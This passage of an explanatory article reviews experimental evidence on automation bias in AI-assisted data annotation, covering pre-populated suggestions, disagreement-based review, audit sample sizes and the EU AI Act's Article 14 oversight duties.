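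The results might also differ for sentences on which the AI was confident. When the AI was right, raters who saw its reasoning and verdict scored about 7 points higher than those who saw only the evidence. If the AI is nearly always right, showing raters only the evidence could lower overall accuracy. The AI was right on 87.7% of the full set of 1,918 sentences, while raters without help averaged 75.1% in the first round of the study.

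The results also changed with practice. In a later round, raters from the same pool had become better at fact-checking, and those without help were right on 82.7% of the full set. Showing evidence no longer helped significantly on the low-confidence sentences, and showing the full output with a verdict and confidence score now lowered the overall odds of a correct answer by about 27%.

Expert annotators may resemble the practised raters more than the new ones. If they already know how to find the evidence, they would gain little from seeing it but could still be misled by a verdict. However, the study did not test experts, and a clinician may benefit from being shown evidence that is slow to find in a long patient record.

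Jain and colleagues got their best result by accepting the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and using the majority vote of human raters for the rest. This combination was right on 89.3% of all sentences when the raters had no help and 91.3% when they saw the evidence. But the unassisted ratings came from the first round and the assisted ones from a later round. By the last round, the combination with unassisted raters had reached 90.3%, so practice could also account for some of the 2-point gain.

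### Showing the model's answer only where it differs

Software can also let annotators finish their work and then show them only the model's answers that differ from theirs. This keeps the first pass independent and saves annotators from reviewing labels they already agree with. But it cannot reveal mistakes that the annotator and the model share, because those never appear as disagreements.

A recent project to relabel ImageNet, a collection of photographs widely used to test image classifiers, offers some evidence on how people respond. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov et al., 2026), trained annotators relabeled 31,250 images, listing every object that belonged to one of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. For 2,972 images, the new labels did not include the original one. Annotators then reviewed these images beside four sets of candidate labels, shown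 in random order and without their sources: the original label, the new labels, and the predictions of two models, GPT-4o and SigLIP 2.

Where GPT-4o's prediction differed from the new labels, annotators adopted it about half the time, alone or together with existing labels. The shares were 52.6% for images with one new label and 49.5% for images with several. But the paper's supplement describes these as shares of all images in the second pass, so it is not entirely clear which images the percentages cover.

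This result does not show that selective display works, because the project did not test it. Kisel and colleagues chose the images because two sets of human labels disagreed, not because GPT-4o disagreed with a person. The annotators also saw three other candidates. No comparison group took a second look without model predictions, so some of the corrections might have happened anyway. The first pass was not independent of software either, because the annotation tool had displayed a model's top 20 predictions for each image.

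Hiding the source of each label should at least make annotators less likely to defer to a label because it came from AI, but a plausible label can still influence someone who is unsure. GPT-4o's accuracy on the difficult images rose from 34% against the first-pass labels to 55% against the revised ones. The rise could come from better labels or from annotators accepting GPT-4o's mistakes. Having annotators label a sample of the same images without seeing model predictions could distinguish these explanations.

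The same research group has since extended the project to all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) say the earlier result showed that annotators were wrong in about half of the disagreements and right in the other half. This overstates how often they were right, because in some of the remaining cases annotators rejected both GPT-4o's prediction and their own earlier labels. Volkov and colleagues also acknowledge that even anonymous, optional predictions "may still nudge" annotators.

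In the Duolingo project, Gao and colleagues selected sentences for relabelling, choosing about twice as many where the LLM and the original annotators disagreed as where they agreed. New annotators labelled these sentences under the revised guidelines, without relying on the model's answers. Judged against the final labels, the original annotators had seldom applied a label wrongly but had often missed about half of the cases where it belonged.

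The researchers deliberately selected sentences on which mistakes were likely, so these figures do not mean that annotators miss half of everything. The rules had also changed. For the labels "male" and "female", the old and new annotations agreed almost perfectly in Japanese and Italian but hardly better than chance in English and Chinese, because annotators had inferred gender differently. Even so, checking where annotations disagree with a model seems to be a useful way to find what the original annotators overlooked, such as a sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!"

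The MIT results give a rough idea of what this approach could achieve in clinical notes. Suppose a note has 100 items and the software finds 76 of them. The control group's figures imply that an annotator working alone would mark about 68 of these 76 and 18 of the 24 it missed, or 86 in total. With pre-populated suggestions, the annotator would keep about 75 and add 14 of the missed items, or 89 in total.

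The software could instead wait until the annotator had finished, then show the 8 items that only it had found. An annotator who accepted nearly all of them would reach a total of about 94. Accepting fewer than about three would leave the total below the 89 reached with pre-populated suggestions.

It is uncertain whether annotators would accept enough of the AI's suggestions. The ImageNet annotators adopted about half of GPT-4o's differing predictions. The veterinary radiologists added only 47 of the roughly 450 findings that they had left out and the AI flagged, though around half of all the AI's flags were wrong. Annotators who know that software will check their work might also search less carefully the first time, which would reduce the benefit. The first pass would take as long as unaided annotation, so this method gives up most of the time that suggestions are meant to save.

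### Whether format matters less than the suggestion itself

These results could also mean that people respond mainly to the presence of a suggestion and that its format makes little difference. Under majority vote, Schroeder and colleagues' crowdworkers adopted similar shares of GPT-4's labels whether the labels appeared as a text list or as pre-filled answers. The meal experiment found no significant difference between showing an explanation alone and showing it with the AI's uncertainty. Even with the slower designs, workers did 22 points worse when the AI's advice was wrong than with no AI.

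The size of the effects partly supports this reading. In the meal experiment, seeing wrong advice immediately lowered people's performance by 41 points, and the slower designs recovered 19 of those points. The presence of the advice therefore mattered more than its form, but form still made a large difference.

The results are easier to reconcile if "form" includes whether and when people see an answer, as well as how it is laid out. A text list and a pre-filled answer look different, but both give people an answer before they have decided for themselves. Differences were larger when researchers changed whether people saw a verdict at all, or what they had to do before seeing it. Changing a suggestion's appearance may therefore achieve little if people still see the answer before making their own decision.

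This explanation does not fit all the evidence. All five workers agreed more often on Schroeder and colleagues' pre-filled labels than on their text lists, so layout may have some effect. Fogliato and colleagues completely changed the timing but found almost no difference in overall accuracy, partly because the radiologists who gave their own answers first made little use of the AI.

For annotation, the largest gap in this evidence is whether people look for items on their own initiative. The veterinary radiologists worked through a fixed list of 33 findings, and the fact-checkers judged one marked sentence at a time, so neither group had to decide where an item might be. The meal experiment required people to notice an ingredient that the AI had missed, but that ingredient was on a menu of about ten choices. An annotator reading a clinical note has no such list, so changing the order or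 content of the suggestions may help less.

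## Designing assistance for annotation work

The right form of assistance depends on what a project will do with its labels. If a note mentions a patient's diabetes three times, a patient registry can miss two of the mentions and still list the patient correctly. In a test set, each missing mention counts as an error for a model that finds it. Levy and colleagues suggest that full assistance may suit labels that people use directly for decisions, because suggestions raised total recall. They are more cautious about labels for training models.

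### Matching assistance to the use of the labels

| Use | Most harmful errors | Suitable assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Patient registry | leaving out a patient, or listing one who does not have the disease | pre-populated suggestions, plus a separate search for conditions the software often misses |
| Training set | errors that follow a pattern | label recommendations, or suggestions after an unaided first pass |
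| Test set | errors shared with a model under test | a vocabulary search box only |

A registry can still include a patient when a reviewer misses one mention of a condition, as long as the record repeats it. A reviewer who finds 58% of unsuggested mentions, the median in the MIT experiment, would find at least one of three mentions 93% of the time if the chances were independent. The true figure is lower, because someone who skips a phrase once will often skip it again. The number of patients missed also depends on what the registry records. A list of patients with heart failure would lose few, but a list of patients whose heart failure had worsened could lose many, because it depends on compound terms such as "decompensated CHF".

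It matters more that people choose the spans themselves when the annotations will train a model, because the model can learn to miss what the software repeatedly misses. Label recommendations leave the choice of spans to the annotator and still halve the time needed to find a label. Pre-populated suggestions would be worth their side effects if they let a team annotate many more notes, but in the MIT experiment they saved only about five minutes over three notes.

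Test sets need the most independence and are usually small enough to annotate without suggestions. Using a different model for the suggestions is only a partial solution, because LLMs share some of their mistakes. A team can still use a model to find errors after the annotators have finished, but it should also recheck a sample of the labels the model agrees with. Rechecking only the disagreements will correct errors that lowered the model's score and leave those that raised it.

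### When people or software should work alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It compared them using Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. The combinations did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23). The loss may be slightly overstated, because the higher of two noisy scores tends to overestimate how well the better one performs.

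Much depended on who was better to begin with. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (0.46), and where the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI (−0.54). One of the studies they cite used the same design for several tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

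Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI.

The pattern has held for newer systems. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covered 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People working with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (−0.35), although only 171 results allowed the second comparison. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step, so the exact figures may contain errors.

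By this rule, people and software should work together on dense clinical notes. In the MIT experiment, the software got the span and label right for about 65% of items, while clinicians without suggestions found 76% or more. For a simple, well-defined field in a report, an LLM may be more accurate than a tired reviewer. In that case, full automation with regular spot checks could be better than having someone review every entry.

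Review can even lower quality. *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2022) reports an online experiment in which people could adjust an algorithm's recommendations before a decision. Their adjustments made the final decisions less accurate, and they were least likely to intervene when a recommendation was at its worst. But the option to adjust raised the share who chose the algorithm over an equally accurate person from 66% to about 73%. An organisation may therefore keep human review because it makes people more willing to use the software, even if it does not improve the results.

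Working without suggestions makes sense for test sets. It also makes sense when the software covers too few items to make up for the loss of initiative, which in the MIT experiment meant less than about 62% of items.

A project can also divide the work by type of item. For example, software could label the medication list while people annotate the physician's narrative from scratch. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned separate subtasks in advance, and their average gain (0.22) could easily be due to chance. In the 2026 analysis, experiments with some division of labour had better results, but Vaccaro and colleagues call this comparison exploratory because those experiments may have differed in other ways.

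### Changing what annotators see

Levy and colleagues propose several remedies but tested none of them. One is to show only suggestions that almost certainly mark a real item, which they recommend because people kept a third of the wrong spans. This would leave fewer errors to catch, but the software would also cover fewer items. If the MIT tool had shown only its high-confidence suggestions, the number of wrong labels would have fallen by more than half, but coverage would have dropped from 76% to about 51%, below the break-even point.

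More precise suggestions alone are also unlikely to restore annotators' initiative. Nine of the MIT participants received suggestions with no wrong spans, and at most one of the nine found a larger share of the unsuggested items than in Stage 1. Showing fewer boxes might help by making the page look less finished, but the experiment did not vary the number of boxes.

Another proposal is to withhold suggestions during the first pass. One person annotates the plain text, and a second person then adds items that the software found and the first person missed. This keeps the suggestions from influencing the first person's search, but it takes as long as unaided annotation and needs a second expert. Using a second person might avoid a problem seen in the veterinary study, where radiologists who had already read an X-ray rarely changed their answers. Someone who hasn't already given an answer may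 be more willing to add items, including wrong ones. No study described here has compared this arrangement with ordinary review of pre-populated suggestions.

The software could also mark spans without labelling them. Annotators would then have to choose each label themselves, so they could not accept "persistence" for a cough with one click. At the speeds measured in the MIT experiment, removing all the labels would add only about 1 second per item on average. But annotators might still pick the same wrong label from a list of recommendations, and the marked spans would still draw attention away from unmarked text. This design is also untested, though the fact-checking experiment gives some support for showing people useful material without a verdict.

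### Feedback on errors and omissions

Levy and colleagues also propose planting wrong suggestions among the real ones and telling annotators when they accept one. This is meant to keep annotators checking, and it would also let the project track undercorrection. However, annotators would spend time on false suggestions, someone would have to remove any that remain, and annotators might start to reject good suggestions too.

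Feedback before the work begins does not seem to be enough, because the MIT participants had received corrections during practice and still accepted some of the wrong labels.

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) shows how hard it can be to learn from feedback. In the study, physicians treated 60 fictitious patients who had an invented disease. A supposed AI had classed half of the patients as highly sensitive to a drug and half as less sensitive, but the drug worked equally well in both groups. After each decision, the physician learned whether the patient had recovered.

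In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered either way, so the drug had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100.

| | Drug that worked (105 physicians) | Useless drug (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
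| Rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rating for "less sensitive" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both | 50 | 0 |

The physicians rated the useless drug almost as highly as the one that worked, but they gave it less often. The outcomes may therefore have had some influence on which drug they chose, with very little effect on how well they thought each drug worked.

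This result shows a risk of relying on indirect feedback. To discover that the drug was useless, a physician had to compare patients who received it with patients who did not. But the physicians left only six or seven of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated on average, and only about three in the first experiment. Because they followed the AI's classes, they saw little of the evidence that could have contradicted those classes. The physicians knew nothing else about the disease, so trusting the AI at the start was reasonable.

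An annotator who sees only a weekly accuracy score would face a similar problem, because the score does not show which suggestions caused the errors. An annotator told that a particular label was wrong would not have to work this out, so the physicians' failure is not strong evidence against planted errors.

Choudhury and colleagues' study comes closer to testing whether feedback helps, because its participants received direct feedback after every case and still accepted half of the wrong recommendations. But no group worked without feedback, so the feedback could have helped somewhat. Feedback seems most likely to help people who know the right answer but don't stop to think, such as those who accepted "persistence".

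Planted errors teach people to check the suggestions but not to search the rest of the page. To address this, Levy and colleagues propose alerts when an annotator skips an item. However, the software can only raise alerts about items it has detected, so they would not help annotators find the ones it missed.

A project could get around this by hiding some good suggestions and alerting annotators who miss those items. But the hidden items would be ones that software finds easily, such as "hypertension", so finding them would be poor practice for spotting compound terms. Notes already fully annotated by experts would provide better practice but would cost much more. Levy and colleagues did not test the planted errors or the alerts.

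### Adjusting for individual reviewers

Levy and colleagues suggest adapting the assistance to each person's early results, because one MIT participant accepted 8% of the wrong labels and another accepted 58%. Someone who accepts too many suggestions would see fewer of them. A short test could identify the extreme cases. With ten wrong suggestions, it would usually distinguish a person who accepts 58% from one who accepts 17%, but it could not reliably distinguish 10% from 20%.

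A test of initiative would need its own set of items that the AI does not suggest. Annotators would have to take the test while seeing suggestions for other items, since their unaided performance did not predict how much they would lose with suggestions. Adapting the assistance to each annotator also makes their labels harder to compare, because they are produced under different conditions. Removing the most trusting reviewers would be simpler, but few projects have enough clinicians to do that.

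A questionnaire on attitudes to AI would be easier to run than a test, but attitudes are an uncertain basis for deciding what help someone should get. Beck and colleagues found that attitudes were the strongest predictor of reviewers' performance in their experiment, and they recommend measuring them and choosing a varied group. But Vinas and colleagues found no significant link between physicians' attitudes to AI and how far the AI's classes influenced their treatment decisions.

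Researchers can also leave the annotation process unchanged and correct for annotators' errors when training the model. Levy and colleagues cite Natarajan and colleagues, who showed that a model that chooses between two classes can learn from faulty labels if researchers know how often each kind of error occurs. The method changes how much each example counts during training.

As a simplified example, suppose reviewers mark only 31% of the compound terms that the AI didn't suggest. Each of these terms they mark could count about three times (1/0.31) to make up for those they missed. The model would also need to treat similar unmarked phrases as doubtful, not as proof that they contain no term.

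This method takes no extra time during annotation, but researchers would first have to compare some of the labels with independent ones to measure the error rates. Any mistake in the few marked examples would count three times. Levy and colleagues say the method would need adapting to spans and skipped items, and they did not try it. The method would not correct the labels in a registry or a test set, where the labels themselves have to be right.

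### Directing experts to disagreements between models

Expert time may be better spent on cases where several models disagree. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a project that labels what tutors do in mathematics lessons, using 29 labels and a "none" option. Two education experts had spent six months developing a codebook, the written rules for applying the labels.

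The researchers went back to the first version of the codebook and had LLMs from six companies use it to label 6,595 tutor remarks. They measured disagreement on each remark with a score based on entropy:

*D* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p* / log₂ 6

Here *p* is the share of the six models that chose a given label, and the sum covers all the labels they chose. *D* is 0 when all six agree, 0.39 when they split evenly between two labels, and 1 when each chooses a different one.

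The experts then helped improve the codebook in three ways. They edited revisions that an LLM had drafted, answered an LLM's questions about unclear rules, and labelled 120 contested remarks, giving their reasons. They did not see the models' answers while labelling. An LLM used the experts' answers and labels to rewrite the rules, and the six models applied each version to 4,032 new remarks that the experts had already labelled.

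| Codebook | Hours per expert | Models' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First version | – | 53.4% |
| Revised by an LLM alone | 0 | 53.1% |
| Experts edited the LLM's revisions | 0.9 | 52.0–53.7% |
| Experts answered questions (best version) | 3.0 | 60.5% |
| Experts labelled contested remarks | 2.8 | 64.9% |
| Experts' own version after six months | about 300 | 57.8% |

Experts helped a lot when they judged hard cases independently, but contributed almost nothing when they reviewed a draft. This fits the idea that people contribute more when they start without an answer. But the experts spent only a third as long reviewing the draft as judging cases, and the two tasks covered different codebook entries, so the form of the task may not explain the whole gap.

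The results also do not mean that three hours of work can replace six months, because the experts had already finished the project when they labelled the contested remarks and could draw on everything they had learned from it. They had also written their codebook for people, whereas the researchers tested it on LLMs. He et al. acknowledge that they studied only one project with two experts.

This approach would direct experts to phrases in clinical notes that only some models mark. It would not find an item that every model misses, because the models' outputs would not differ there. A project would still need people to read some complete notes unaided.

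### A small audit

A project can test whether suggestions reduce its annotators' initiative by having them annotate some notes with suggestions and some without. The software should process all the notes but hide its output in the unassisted ones, so that researchers can compare unsuggested recall (the share of correct annotations missed by the software that the annotators found) between the two sets. The gold standard needs to be created by other experts working blind.

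The MIT figures give an idea of the size needed. The Stage 2 notes had about 150 items each, and 24% had no suggestion, which makes 36 unsuggested items per note. Six notes in each arm would contain 216. If annotators find 74% of these items without suggestions and 58% with them, the standard error of the difference is:

√(0.74 × 0.26/216 + 0.58 × 0.42/216) = 0.045, or 4.5 percentage points

A 95% confidence interval around the 16-point gap would run from about 7 to 25 points, so the audit could detect a loss of this size. The six assisted notes would also contain about 100 wrong labels, enough to estimate the share that people accept with a margin of error of about 7 points.

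This calculation treats every item as independent evidence, which is too optimistic. Items in the same note resemble one another, because one note may be full of unusual abbreviations while another is easy to read. Statisticians allow for this with a design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of items per note and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a note. With 36 items and a correlation of only 0.05, the design effect is 2.75. The standard error rises to about 7.4 points, and the audit would need about 17 notes per arm to bring it back down.

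Beck and colleagues allowed for a design effect of only 1.25 when planning their experiment, but each worker judged just ten tables. An audit can reduce the problem by using the same notes in both arms and having different people annotate each note with and without suggestions. Differences in difficulty between notes then largely cancel out, and both arms can use the same gold standard.

Annotators also vary in how much their scores change. The four MIT participants whose scores Levy and colleagues report lost 26, 15, 10 and 1 points between the stages, a standard deviation of about 10. With only four annotators, that variation alone gives the average loss a standard error of about 5 points, however many notes they read. More notes would give a more precise answer about those four people, which may be all the project needs. Learning about clinicians in general would require more clinicians.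 Each should annotate some notes with suggestions and some without, so that a careful annotator counts in both arms.

### Awareness of automation bias in EU law

The consolidated text of the EU's AI Act on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to enable the people who oversee them to "remain aware" of a possible tendency to over-rely on the output. The Act's term for this is automation bias. Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limitations, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.

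These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment or education. Leaseurope, a trade federation, gives the date as 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices. A tool that labels old notes for research would probably not count as high-risk, but software that marks possible cancers for a radiologist might.

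Awareness may not be enough to change what people do. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, warn that suppliers could treat the duty as a requirement to display a notice. They also point out that the duty falls on the supplier, while the organisation using the system controls some causes of the bias, such as workload and training. A strong warning could also make people reject good advice.

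There is little evidence that awareness of possible bias helps annotators. Only one MIT participant said in the survey that label recommendations might bias people, and that person had the highest label accuracy on the difficult items. This is encouraging, but it is one person, who may just have been careful. The physicians in Pakistan made more errors when they received flawed advice, despite their training.

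The wording of Article 14 also fits wrong suggestions better than missing ones. A reviewer can override a wrong label, but when the software misses a disease, there is no output to override. The duty to explain a system's limitations could cover such omissions if suppliers had to state which kinds of items their software tends to miss. Reviewers would then know where to search, which they can't learn from a general warning about bias.

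When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, the Act requires more than awareness of automation bias. Two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 14 as a whole should require measures that actually reduce automation bias, and that technical standards should draw on current research. They expect enforcement to be difficult, because no one can prove bias from a single decision and the correct outcome is often unknown. Bias is easier to check for in annotation, since experts can establish the correct labels for a sample of notes.
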